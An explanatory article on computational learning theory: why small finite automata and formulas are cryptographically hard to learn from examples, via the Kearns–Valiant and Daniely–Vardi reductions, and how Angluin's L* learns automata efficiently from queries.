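# Cryptographic hardness of learning simple models, and what it means for idealized agents

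## What does it mean for a class of models to be hard to learn?

Computational learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies what an algorithm can learn from data, how much data it needs and how long the computation takes. Its standard framework dates from Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable". One of the field's main findings is that for some classes of simple rules, a few thousand examples contain enough information to identify a good rule, but no known algorithm can find it in reasonable time. An algorithm that could would also break standard cryptography. The difficulty of finding such rules matters for theories of ideal reasoning, because a theory that describes a perfect reasoner by the conclusions it draws usually ignores computing time.

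### PAC learning

Valiant's framework is called PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". Servedio (2025) describes the set-up in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. There is a set of possible inputs, such as all strings of n bits, and a true rule that labels every input 0 or 1. The learner does not know the true rule, but it does know the hypothesis class, the set of possible rules from which the true one comes. (The problem is called realizable when the true rule is in this set.) The learner then receives inputs drawn at random from a fixed source, each with its correct label. These are called passive examples because the learner does not choose them. From them it must produce a rule, which is then tested on new inputs from the same source.

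The error parameter ε is the largest share of new inputs on which the learner's rule may be wrong, and the confidence parameter δ is the largest allowed probability that the learner fails to find such a rule. An algorithm PAC-learns a class if, for every rule in the class, every source of inputs and every choice of ε and δ, it has probability at least 1 − δ of producing a rule with error at most ε. It is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially (like n² or n³, not like 2ⁿ) in the length of the inputs, the size of the true rule, 1/ε and 1/δ. A class is hard to learn if no efficient algorithm PAC-learns it.

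In *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, Kearns explains why both ε and δ are needed, using a learner that must tell lions from other animals by a list of yes-or-no attributes. The true rule is that a lion is a mammal, is large, has claws and has four legs. Valiant's algorithm for this kind of rule starts by requiring every attribute and its opposite, then removes each requirement that some lion in the sample fails to meet. The first lion removes "has wings", and the first lioness removes "has a mane". Suppose that very small lions exist but are so rare that none appeared in the sample. The learned rule still requires large size, so it misclassifies those few animals, and ε allows for this kind of error. Or suppose that, by bad luck, every lion in the sample could walk on two legs. The learned rule then requires that ability and is wrong about most lions, and δ allows for the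 small chance of drawing such an unrepresentative sample.

The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples. In another of Kearns's illustrations, a child who has learned about danger in the jungle may not recognise an oncoming truck as a danger.

### Automata, formulas and circuits

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. Its only memory is the state it is in. For example, a DFA with three states can recognise the binary numbers divisible by three. Each state stands for a remainder. Reading another digit doubles the number so far and adds 0 or 1, so the old remainder and the new digit determine the new remainder.

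| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder 0 (start) | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Remainder 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Remainder 2 | 1 | 2 | No |

On the string 110, which is six, the machine goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and stays there, so it accepts. On 101, which is five, it goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and stays at 2, so it rejects.

A Boolean formula combines yes-or-no variables with AND, OR and NOT, as in (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR x₃. A circuit is a network of gates that perform the same operations, but one gate's output can feed several others, whereas in a formula, a repeated part must be written out each time. A circuit is small if its size is polynomial in the number of input bits. Small circuits are a very broad class, since they can do whatever a short, fast computer program can do on inputs of a given length.

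### How many examples are enough?

For any finite hypothesis class, a short counting argument answers this. Call a rule bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule gives the right label on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples all right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule at all survives the sample is below |H| × e^(−εm). That is at most δ as soon as

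m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)).

From then on the learner can pick any rule in the class that fits all the examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ that rule will be a good one. The bound depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm. *PHYS771 Lecture 15*, Granade's notes of a lecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives this as the key point. The logarithm is, up to a constant factor, the number of bits it takes to write down one rule.

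An automaton with 20 states over two symbols has a next state for each state and symbol, which makes 40 choices among 20 options, and each state either accepts or does not. With the first state fixed as the start, that gives 20⁴⁰ × 2²⁰ machines, so about 193 bits describe any one of them. (This count is too high, because renumbering the states gives the same machine.) The natural logarithm of this count is about 133.7, so for 5% error with 99% confidence, the bound is (133.7 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 2,770 examples.

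Learning a circuit takes more examples, but not vastly more. A circuit of 1,000 gates on 100 input bits takes roughly 22,000 bits to describe, since each gate needs a type and two sources, and the same calculation gives about 302,000 examples. That is a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

Some classes are hard to learn simply because they require too many examples. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Rivest describes one such class, the set of all Boolean functions on n bits. The number of examples needed to learn it is exponential in n, because knowing the label of one input doesn't help predict the label of another. Small automata and small circuits don't require this many examples.

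### Finding the rule

The counting bound applies only if the learner finds a rule that fits the examples. The learner could try every rule in turn, but there are about 10⁵⁸ descriptions of 20-state automata. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 10⁴⁰ seconds to test them all, which is more than 10²² times the age of the universe.

A problem can have a large number of candidates and still be easy, though. In the parity problem, the true rule labels an input 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in a hidden set of bit positions. For 193-bit inputs there are 2¹⁹³ such rules, about as many as there are descriptions of 20-state automata, so the counting bound is again about 2,770 examples. But here the learner can find the rule in well under a second on an ordinary computer.

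The reason is that each example is a linear equation. Write sᵢ = 1 if position i is in the hidden set and 0 if not, and do arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. With four-bit inputs, the example 0100 with label 0 means s₂ = 0. The example 1100 with label 1 means s₁ + s₂ = 1, so s₁ = 1. Similarly, 0110 with label 1 means s₂ + s₃ = 1, so s₃ = 1, and 0011 with label 1 means s₃ + s₄ = 1, so s₄ = 0. The hidden set is therefore the first and third positions. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of cancelling unknowns one at a time, solves such equations for any number of bits in polynomial time. The method depends on every label being right, because a single wrong label puts a false equation into the system. Noisy parity, in which some labels are wrong, is a very different problem.

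Learning a class quickly requires some structure that an algorithm can exploit, as linear equations allow for parity. Nobody knows of such a structure for finite automata learned from passive examples, and cryptography gives good evidence that none exists. This claim is about how computing time grows as automata get larger, not about automata with 20 states in particular.

### Proper and improper learning

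How hard a class is to learn can depend as much on the form the answer must take as on the class. In proper learning, the learner must output a member of the hypothesis class, whereas in improper learning it may output any efficiently computable predictor.

Servedio's example is the class of formulas made of three ANDs joined by OR. Finding such a formula that fits a set of examples is as hard as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Each point of the network becomes a positive example with a 0 in that point's position and 1s elsewhere, and each link becomes a negative example with 0s in the positions of its two ends and 1s elsewhere. Such a formula fits these examples exactly when the colouring exists. Three-colouring is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are fast to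 check. Therefore, no fast algorithm can properly learn these formulas unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all such problems.

Yet improper learning of the same class is easy. Multiplying out the brackets turns any such formula into an AND of ORs, each with at most three variables or negated variables. With 100 variables, there are at most 8 million of these ORs. The learner treats each one as a new attribute and runs the lion algorithm on them. The resulting formula has the wrong form for proper learning, but it predicts well.

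A proof that a class is hard to learn even improperly is a much stronger result than a proof that it is hard to learn properly, because it holds whatever format the learner uses for its answer. The answer must still allow predictions to be computed efficiently. Otherwise, a learner could return the raw examples with an instruction to search through all the rules for one that fits them.

### Queries

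A learner can also ask a teacher questions. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defined several kinds, two of which became standard. In a membership query, the learner picks an input and receives its correct label. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or gives an input on which it is wrong.

Angluin illustrates membership and equivalence queries with a learner that does not know which poker hands beat which. In a membership query, the learner shows the teacher two hands and asks whether the first one wins. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a general rule, such as that the first hand wins if it has two or three cards of equal value. The teacher rejects this rule and might give a pair of twos losing to a pair of jacks as a counterexample.

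Few teachers can judge a complete rule, but a learner can use random examples instead, by testing its proposed rule on a fresh batch. Any mistake serves as a counterexample, and if there are none, the rule is probably good enough. For 5% error and 99% confidence, 93 examples are enough for a single query, and a learner that makes many queries needs somewhat larger batches. Random examples can't replace membership queries, because a random source may never produce the input the learner wants to ask about.

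Learning a rule exactly can be harder than PAC learning it, even with queries. Suppose the true rule accepts only one secret n-bit password. Each membership query, or each equivalence query that proposes a password, may rule out just one candidate, so finding the password can take 2ⁿ − 1 questions. PAC learning the same class is trivial because, if the password never appears among the examples, a rule that accepts another unseen string will almost always be right.

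### What cryptography supplies

Rivest calls machine learning and codebreaking "sister fields". A codebreaker typically knows the general system but not the secret key, just as a learner knows the hypothesis class but not the true rule. Both work from pairs of inputs and outputs, and a codebreaker who can choose the messages is like a learner with membership queries. Hardness proofs rely mainly on three ideas from cryptography.

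A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on a random input. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. An ordinary computer can find the product quickly, but nobody has published a fast way for it to recover the primes.

A pseudorandom function is an efficiently computable function with a secret key that no efficient observer can distinguish from a random function, even when the observer chooses the inputs. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* recounts something similar from Alan Turing, who had a small program on a Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and who defied anyone to predict its replies to untried values. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's *How to Construct Random Functions* showed how to build pseudorandom functions from one-way functions, and pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do.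 By the counting bound, about 1,870 examples are enough to determine a function with a 128-bit key to within 5% error. But no efficient learner can reach that accuracy, because it would then predict the function's values on new inputs, which nobody can do for a random function, and so would distinguish the two.

Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secrets. Alice publishes a procedure for encrypting messages and keeps secret a piece of information, called the trapdoor, without which decryption is infeasible. Bob encrypts a message with the published procedure, and Eve, who intercepts it, cannot read it. Kearns points out that this is useful for learning theory because Eve can also encrypt as many messages as she likes. Each one gives her a correct example of the decryption function, with the encrypted text as input and the original message as output. If she could learn the decryption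 function from such examples, the encryption would be insecure.

### Why every hardness result needs an assumption

All of these hardness results are conditional because nobody has proved that P differs from NP, though most researchers expect that it does. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether the two are equal is the main open question in theoretical computer science.

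Suppose P equals NP. Deciding whether some circuit within a given size limit fits every example in a sample is a problem in NP, because we can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it on the examples. A fast algorithm therefore solves it. We can use that algorithm to find the circuit by fixing its description one bit at a time and checking after each bit whether a solution remains. By the counting bound, a small circuit that fits enough examples predicts well. Servedio concludes that every reasonable class, including the class of all small circuits, would be efficiently learnable. Bogdanov and Rosen note that pseudorandom functions could not exist, since searching for a key that fits the observed values is also a problem in NP. An unconditional proof that small circuits are hard to learn would therefore also prove that P and NP differ.

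The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the P vs NP question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each taken a step towards an answer by releasing a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the field had regarded this counterpart as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. The result does not settle what circuits of logic gates can do.

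Most proofs that a class is hard to learn improperly need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would only imply that some problems have hard instances. Encryption requires instances that are hard when generated at random, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies these exist. The proofs therefore assume, for example, that one-way functions exist, or that factoring the product of two large random primes takes more than polynomial time.

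## Why are small finite automata hard to learn from examples?

The earliest hardness results for finite automata apply only to proper learning, in which the learner must output an automaton. They leave open whether a learner could predict just as well with another kind of rule. Kearns and Valiant ruled this out under cryptographic assumptions in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) by showing how an eavesdropper could use any efficient learner for automata to read encrypted messages.

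### Finding the smallest automaton that fits

Suppose a learner has a list of strings, each marked "accept" or "reject", and wants the smallest automaton that classifies them all correctly. Gold and Angluin each proved in 1978 that this problem is NP-hard. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) presents a short proof by Zhang (2020). The proof uses network colouring, the same problem that makes three ANDs joined by OR hard to learn properly.

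For example, a small network might have three points, A, B and C, and two links, A–B and B–C. Each point and each link becomes a symbol, and the examples are strings of at most two symbols.

| String | Label |
|---|---|
| The empty string | Accept |
| A on its own, B on its own, C on its own | Reject |
| A, then A–B | Accept |
| B, then A–B | Reject |
| B, then B–C | Accept |
| C, then B–C | Reject |

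After reading a single point, the automaton must be in a rejecting state, and we can treat that state as the point's colour. The automaton must accept A followed by the symbol A–B, but reject B followed by the same symbol. Since the next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol, A and B must lead to different states, and so must B and C. The start state accepts the empty string, so an automaton with three states has at most two rejecting ones. It can therefore fit the examples only if two colours are enough for the network. They are enough here because A and C can share one. In general, an automaton with K + 1 states can fit the examples exactly when K colours are enough. An algorithm that always found the smallest automaton would therefore solve the colouring problem.

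An efficient proper PAC learner would do the same, apart from a small chance of failure. Warmuth explains why in *Towards Representation Independence in PAC Learning*. Suppose there are 100 examples, each drawn with probability 1/100, and the error parameter ε is set below 1/100. A rule that is wrong on even one example has an error of at least 1/100, so the learner can succeed only with a rule that fits them all.

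An automaton with the square of the minimum number of states would be small enough for prediction, because the counting bound would only require a larger sample. But Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fitting automaton with at most m^c states, where m is the smallest number of states that can fit the examples and c is any fixed power. Dumitru and colleagues also cite a 2014 result by Chalermsook and colleagues that, for a sample of size n, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of even n^0.99 of the minimum, again unless P = NP. A trivial method comes within a factor of about n by giving every beginning of every example string its own state, but the resulting automaton memorises the examples and is no use for predicting anything else.

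Dumitru and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-complete even when the examples are all the prefixes of a single string of 0s and 1s. An observer has only such examples when they watch a machine run once, see an output at every step and cannot restart it.

### What these results leave open

None of this rules out efficient prediction. As Kearns and Valiant note, Pitt and Warmuth's theorem still allows a learner whose automata grow as the error parameter shrinks, or one that doesn't use automata at all. This is a real possibility, since an OR of three ANDs becomes easy to learn once the answer may take another form.

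Colouring arguments can't show that learning is hard when the learner may choose its own format. They rely on a small automaton fitting the examples only if the colouring exists. A learner free to choose its format could output a table of the examples, which fits them either way, so its success wouldn't show whether the colouring exists. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, describe this freedom as the main obstacle to proving that learning problems are hard. They think it unlikely that anyone can derive such results from P ≠ NP without a dramatic breakthrough in complexity theory.

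Cryptography can get around the obstacle. Pseudorandom functions already show that small circuits are hard to learn in any format. However, a general one-way function only guarantees a hard class of polynomial-size circuits, and automata are much weaker than circuits. A proof for automata needs a cipher simple enough for an automaton to decrypt with the key.

### An eavesdropper with a learner

Kearns and Valiant started from RSA, the public-key cipher that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1978. Servedio presents a version that uses cubes. Alice picks two large primes, p and q, each of which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and publishes their product N. A message is a number x that is smaller than N and shares no factor with it. To encrypt it, Bob computes x³ and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. (This is called working modulo N.)

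To decrypt, Alice raises the encrypted number to the power

d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1) / 3,

again modulo N. This works because raising x to the power (p − 1)(q − 1) always gives 1 modulo N. Cubing x and then raising the result to the power d amounts to raising x to the power 2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1, which gives 1 × 1 × x. Alice can compute d because she knows p and q. Nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find cube roots modulo N without them.

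With p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55 and d is (2 × 4 × 10 + 1) / 3 = 27. The message 2 encrypts to 8, so Alice must compute 8²⁷ modulo 55. She squares repeatedly, taking the remainder each time, and gets 8, 9, 26, 16 and 36 for 8¹, 8², 8⁴, 8⁸ and 8¹⁶. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, she multiplies 8, 9, 16 and 36. Modulo 55, 8 × 9 is 17, 17 × 16 is 52, and 52 × 36 is 2, which is the original message.

Eve knows N but not p, q or d. An efficient learner for the decryption function would let her break the cipher in four steps:

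1. She encrypts random messages and labels each encrypted number 1 if the message was odd and 0 if it was even.
2. She gives these examples to the learning algorithm, which returns a rule for predicting the label of a new encrypted number.
3. She intercepts an encrypted message from Bob and applies the rule to it, which tells her whether Bob's message is odd or even.
4. She recovers the rest of the message by a method that Alexi and colleagues published in 1988. It turns any efficient way of predicting this one bit, even one that is only slightly better than guessing, into a way of finding the whole message.

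The PAC guarantee applies in step 3 because, if Bob's message is random, it comes from the same source as Eve's own examples. Eve runs the rule without looking inside it, so the argument covers improper learners. It also covers weak learners, whose rules only have to be right with probability 1/2 plus some small margin, such as 1/n or 1/n², because that would be enough for step 4.

Eve has all the information she needs to decrypt every message, and her only obstacle is computation. N determines p and q, and therefore the entire decryption function, so with unlimited computing time she could factor N and decrypt without any examples.

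Breaking RSA may be easier than factoring, so Kearns and Valiant also gave a version in which the learner would let Eve factor N. It uses squares instead of cubes, and primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. (The product of two such primes is a Blum integer.) Eve can factor N if she has a method for finding square roots modulo N. For example, if N = 77, she can square 9 to get 4 modulo 77, then use the method to find a square root of 4. The method is given only the 4, not the root she started with, so it may well return 2 instead of 9. The difference between 9 and 2 is 7, a factor of 77. If the method returns her own root, or 77 minus that root, she tries again with another number.

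### Moving the squaring into the input

So far, the argument shows only that circuits are hard to learn if they can raise numbers to large powers modulo N. This takes too much computation for a small formula. Each squaring in Alice's method needs the result of the one before, and if N has 2,048 bits, there are about 2,000 squarings in a row. Because a formula can't reuse earlier results as a circuit can, its size can double with every layer of gates, and a chain this long would make it enormous.

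Kearns and Valiant solved this problem by changing the input so that each example contains N, the encrypted number, and the encrypted number's repeated squares. This can't make the cipher weaker, because Eve could already compute the squares without the key. The table below shows some examples she could make when N is 55. She doesn't know which powers Alice uses, so she includes the 32nd power as well.

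| Message (Eve's learner doesn't see this) | Encrypted number and its repeated squares, modulo 55 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8, 9, 26, 16, 36, 31 | 0 |
| 3 | 27, 14, 31, 26, 16, 36 | 1 |
| 4 | 9, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 | 0 |
| 7 | 13, 4, 16, 36, 31, 26 | 1 |

To decrypt any row, Alice multiplies the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers modulo 55. In the last row, for example, 13 × 4 × 36 × 31 is 7 modulo 55. The secret is now just the set of positions to multiply, so the problem looks a little like parity, where the secret is also a set of positions. Gaussian elimination finds the set quickly for parity, but nobody has published a comparable method for products modulo a large number with unknown factors.

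A circuit can multiply a list of numbers by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. This takes only 11 rounds for 2,000 numbers. But each round needs several layers of gates, which would make the formula slightly too large. Beame, Cook and Hoover found a better circuit in 1986. Its depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, grows only as the logarithm of the input length n. A circuit of depth c × log₂ n turns into a formula of size about 2^(c log₂ n), or n^c, which is polynomial.

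An efficient learner for polynomial-size formulas would therefore break RSA and factor Blum integers. The trick does make the input longer. In Kearns and Valiant's construction, two 1,024-bit primes lead to examples of up to about 4.2 million bits each. This length is still polynomial in the length of the key, so the conclusion holds.

### From formulas to automata

A formula can use any bit of the input at any point, but an automaton can't go back to an earlier bit. This can make an automaton enormous. Consider a formula of a type that Warmuth discusses:

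(x₁ AND x₂₁) OR (x₂ AND x₂₂) OR … OR (x₂₀ AND x₄₀).

After reading 20 bits, an automaton needs a different state for every combination of those bits, because any one of them could decide the answer later. That is 2²⁰ states, or more than a million, and each further pair of variables doubles the number.

Repeating the input solves this. If the string consists of 20 copies of the same 40 bits, the automaton can check x₁ and x₂₁ in the first copy, x₂ and x₂₂ in the second, and so on. It only has to track its place in the string and the value of one bit, which takes fewer than 2,000 states.

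The same idea works for every formula that comes from a circuit of logarithmic depth. A computer can evaluate such a formula one branch at a time, storing only a couple of bits per layer to record the current branch and the result so far. It therefore needs about c × log₂ n bits of memory for some constant c. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible configurations, so this one has only about n^c.

We can now build an automaton that imitates the computer. It has one state for each combination of a memory configuration and a position in the current copy of the input. When the computer would look up a bit, the automaton reads on until it reaches that bit, updates the configuration, and skips to the start of the next copy. The computer can't return to an earlier configuration without looping forever, so the automaton never needs more copies than the computer has configurations. Both the number of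 states and the length of the string are polynomial.

Eve can use this to turn a learner for automata into a learner for decryption. She repeats each of her inputs the required number of times, keeps the labels, and gives the results to the automaton learner. She can't write down the automaton that fits these examples, because it contains Alice's key, but the learner's guarantee requires only that such an automaton exists.

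Kearns and Valiant conclude that any efficient algorithm that learns polynomial-size automata from passive examples, even slightly better than by guessing, could be used to break RSA and factor Blum integers. The result holds even if all the strings have the same length. It also holds for automata that are small compared with the strings they read, such as those with √n states for strings of length n, because we can pad the strings with symbols that the automaton ignores. It does not hold for learners that can make membership and equivalence queries, because Angluin's algorithm uses these to learn automata efficiently.

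Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz derived the hardness of learning automata without number theory, from an assumption about random logic puzzles called K-SAT formulas. Each constraint rules out one combination of values for K of the variables. When there are many random constraints, almost certainly no assignment satisfies all of them, but proving this for a given puzzle seems to be difficult. They assume that no efficient algorithm can do it for most random puzzles if the number of constraints is not too large. Their proof converts the constraints into labelled examples. If the puzzle has a solution, a simple rule fits the examples, but if the puzzle is random, any rule that an efficient learner could produce almost certainly fits them badly. Someone with a good learner could therefore recognize most random puzzles as unsolvable by checking how well its answer fits, which would contradict the assumption.

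### Uniformly random strings

The examples in Kearns and Valiant's proof are unusual strings, each consisting of many copies of a list in which every number is the square of the previous one modulo N. In 1989, Pitt asked whether automata are easy to learn from uniformly random strings instead, in which every bit is an independent coin toss. The question remained open for more than 30 years. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, proved that learning automata is hard in this case too, under a different assumption.

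A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. It is local if each output bit depends on only k bits of the seed, where k stays fixed as the seed gets longer. Goldreich proposed a design of this type in 2000. For each output bit, it picks k positions in the seed at random and makes the choice public. A fixed rule P then combines the seed bits at those positions into one output bit. One candidate for P, from Applebaum and Lovett, takes the parity of some of the k bits and flips the result if most of the others are 1.

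Daniely and Vardi assume that for every power s, there is some k and some rule P for which a seed of n bits gives n^s output bits that look random. This means that when an efficient algorithm tries to recognise the generator's output, its probability of answering "generator" on real output exceeds its probability of doing so on coin tosses by at most 1/3. Cryptography usually makes the stronger requirement that this difference be negligible. The proof for automata doesn't depend on any particular choice of P.

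Such a generator defines a learning problem in which the input is a list of k positions, the label is the output bit for that list, and the hidden rule is the seed. A learner that could predict the labels of new lists would show that the output is not random, since random bits can't be predicted. The generator must produce enough bits for both the learner's training examples and a separate test, so the assumption covers every power s.

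The harder part of the proof is hiding these lists inside uniformly random strings. Daniely and Vardi first write each list as n groups of k bits, where bit j of group i is 1 if position i is the j-th item on the list. With n = 4 and k = 2, the list "3, 1" becomes 01 00 10 00. A valid list contains only k 1s, whereas about half the bits of a random string are 1s, so they replace each bit with a block of log₂ n bits that counts as a 1 only if all of its bits are 1. A random block has a 1/n chance of counting as a 1, so a stretch of nk random blocks contains k such blocks on average. Since a list requires k 1s, the stretch has a reasonable chance of encoding a valid list. If the string has enough of these stretches, at least one almost certainly encodes a valid list, and the first valid list determines the label.

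An automaton with at most n³ states can compute these labels. The seed is built into its transitions. When it finds a 1 in group i, it stores the i-th bit of the seed, and at the end of a valid list it applies P to the k stored bits.

To test whether some bits came from the generator, we take a uniformly random string and replace the first valid list in it with one of the generator's lists, written in random blocks. We label the string with the corresponding output bit. Swapping one random list for another leaves the string uniformly random, so the learner's guarantee still applies. If the bits came from the generator, the automaton fits the examples and the learner must beat guessing on new ones, which it can't do by any significant margin if the bits are coin tosses.

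Daniely and Vardi conclude that no efficient algorithm can learn automata from uniformly random strings with even a small advantage over guessing, such as 1/n or 1/n². They had to prove this directly. When a learner must work for every source of inputs, a technique called boosting can turn a slight advantage into high accuracy, so if high accuracy is hard to achieve, so is a slight advantage. But boosting changes how often each input appears, so this argument fails when the source is fixed, as it is here.

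The input strings in this result are ordinary, but each automaton has a random seed built into it. The theorem does not show that an automaton with randomly chosen transitions would be hard to learn.

### More informative labels

Under cryptographic assumptions, finite automata remain hard to learn even when the learner gets more than one label per string. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) show this in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*. Their learner sees only accepted strings, but gets extra labels for every beginning of each string. These labels show whether the automaton accepts the string up to that point, and which next symbols could still lead to an accepted string. Earlier researchers had used this set-up to test neural networks that process sequences. The paper's construction makes almost all of the extra labels uninformative, so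 a learner that succeeded with them could also succeed with one label per string.

It is still unknown whether a learner that sees only accepted strings, without the extra labels, could efficiently generate new accepted strings. According to *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), the hardness of predicting the next symbol does not immediately imply that this task is hard.

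## How do queries make finite automata learnable?

A learner that can make both membership and equivalence queries can learn any finite automaton efficiently. Dana Angluin proved this in 1987, in "Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples", with an algorithm called L*. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, and the algorithm's final automaton is correct on every string, not just on most strings from a given source.

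### What a state is

The learner only finds out whether the hidden automaton accepts a string. It never sees the automaton's states, so it needs a way to recognise a state from behaviour alone.

Suppose an automaton accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3. It can be in the same state after reading 1 as after reading 0100. Both strings contain one 1, so adding the same symbols to each gives two strings that the automaton must either both accept or both reject. It cannot be in the same state after 1 as after 11, because if another 1 follows, the first string becomes 11, which it must reject, and the second becomes 111, which it must accept.

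Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, call a continuation like this a distinguishing string. Two strings belong to the same class if no continuation distinguishes them, that is, if they have the same futures. The smallest automaton for a language has exactly one state for each class. When the automaton reads a symbol, it moves from the class of a string to the class of that string with the symbol added. Any string in the class gives the same result, because two strings with the same futures still have the same futures after the same symbol is added to both. This example has three classes, one for each remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 3.

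A learner can't test every continuation, since there are infinitely many. L* tests a short list of continuations and treats two strings as equivalent until a continuation on the list separates them. It adds to the list when it finds evidence that the list is too short.

### The observation table

L* keeps its results in a table. Each row is labeled with a string and each column with a continuation, which Angluin called an experiment. An entry is 1 if the hidden automaton accepts the row's string followed by the column's experiment, and 0 otherwise, so each entry takes one membership query.

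The upper part of the table contains strings that lead to the states found so far. The lower part contains those strings with one more symbol added, and shows where the transitions go. At the start, the empty string is the only string in the upper part and the only experiment.

Before it proposes an automaton, L* checks the table for two kinds of defect:

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part matches some row in the upper part. If one doesn't, a transition leads to a state that the upper part lacks. L* moves that string to the upper part and adds its one-symbol extensions to the lower part.
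- The table is consistent if any two upper strings with matching rows still have matching rows after the same symbol is added to both. If they don't, the two strings belong to different states, and some experiment e tells them apart after some symbol a. L* adds a new experiment, a followed by e.

When the table passes both checks, L* builds an automaton with one state for each distinct row in the upper part. The start state is the row of the empty string, and a state accepts if its entry for the empty experiment is 1. L* then makes an equivalence query. If it receives a counterexample, it adds that string and all its prefixes to the upper part and repeats the checks. *Learning Automata* (2024) gives the whole procedure in 18 lines of pseudocode.

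### A worked run

Suppose the hidden automaton accepts the strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3. L* first queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The automaton accepts the first two, since zero is divisible by 3, and rejects the third. The table isn't closed, because the row for 1 matches no row in the upper part. L* moves 1 to the upper part and queries 10 and 11.

| Part | String | Add nothing |
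|---|---|---|
| Upper | Empty | 1 |
| Upper | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | 10 | 0 |
| Lower | 11 | 0 |

This table is closed and consistent, so L* proposes an automaton with two states. The automaton starts in the accepting state and stays there while it reads 0s. The first 1 takes it to the rejecting state, which it never leaves. It accepts exactly the strings that contain no 1s.

The teacher returns the counterexample 111, and L* adds 11 and 111 to the upper part, which already contains 1. The strings 1 and 11 have the same row, since the hidden automaton rejects both. But appending 1 to each gives 11 and 111, which have different rows. This makes the table inconsistent, so L* adds the experiment "1".

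| Part | String | Add nothing | Add 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Empty | 1 | 0 |
| Upper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | 111 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | 110 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | 1110 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | 1111 | 0 | 0 |

The upper part of the table now has three distinct rows. The empty string and 111 have the same row, and their rows still match when the same symbol, 0 or 1, is appended to both, so the table is consistent. It is also closed, so L* builds its second conjecture from it.

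| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, 0 (start) | Row 1, 0 | Row 0, 0 | Yes |
| Row 0, 0 | Row 0, 0 | Row 0, 1 | No |
| Row 0, 1 | Row 0, 1 | Row 1, 0 | No |

The teacher confirms it. The run took membership queries about 14 different strings, and two equivalence queries.

### Why each wrong conjecture adds a state

Two strings that lead to the same state of the hidden automaton have the same row, whatever the experiments are. The number of distinct rows therefore never exceeds n, the number of states in the smallest automaton for the language.

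Every counterexample forces at least one new distinct row. Suppose that L* has added a counterexample and all its prefixes, and that the table is still closed and consistent with no new rows. The empty string has the row of the old start state, and by consistency each further symbol of the counterexample leads to the same row as in the old conjecture. The complete counterexample therefore ends in the row that the old conjecture predicted. That row gives it the old conjecture's label, which the teacher has just said is wrong. So the table must have gained a new row or become inconsistent. If it is inconsistent, L* adds an experiment that splits a row in two, as happened to the row that 1 and 11 shared.

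L* therefore makes at most n conjectures, and the last one is correct. The number of membership queries follows from the size of the table. Let k be the number of symbols and m the length of the longest counterexample. There are at most n experiments, because each one after the first splits a row. The upper part starts with one string, gains at most n − 1 when L* closes the table, and gains at most m for each of at most n − 1 counterexamples. Each upper string comes with k extensions, so the number of entries is at most

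(k + 1) × (n + m(n − 1)) × n.

This bound is 81 for the worked run, in which L* queried 14 strings. For a 20-state automaton over two symbols, with counterexamples of up to 100 symbols, it is 115,200. The rest of the work is comparing rows, so the running time is also polynomial in n, m and k.

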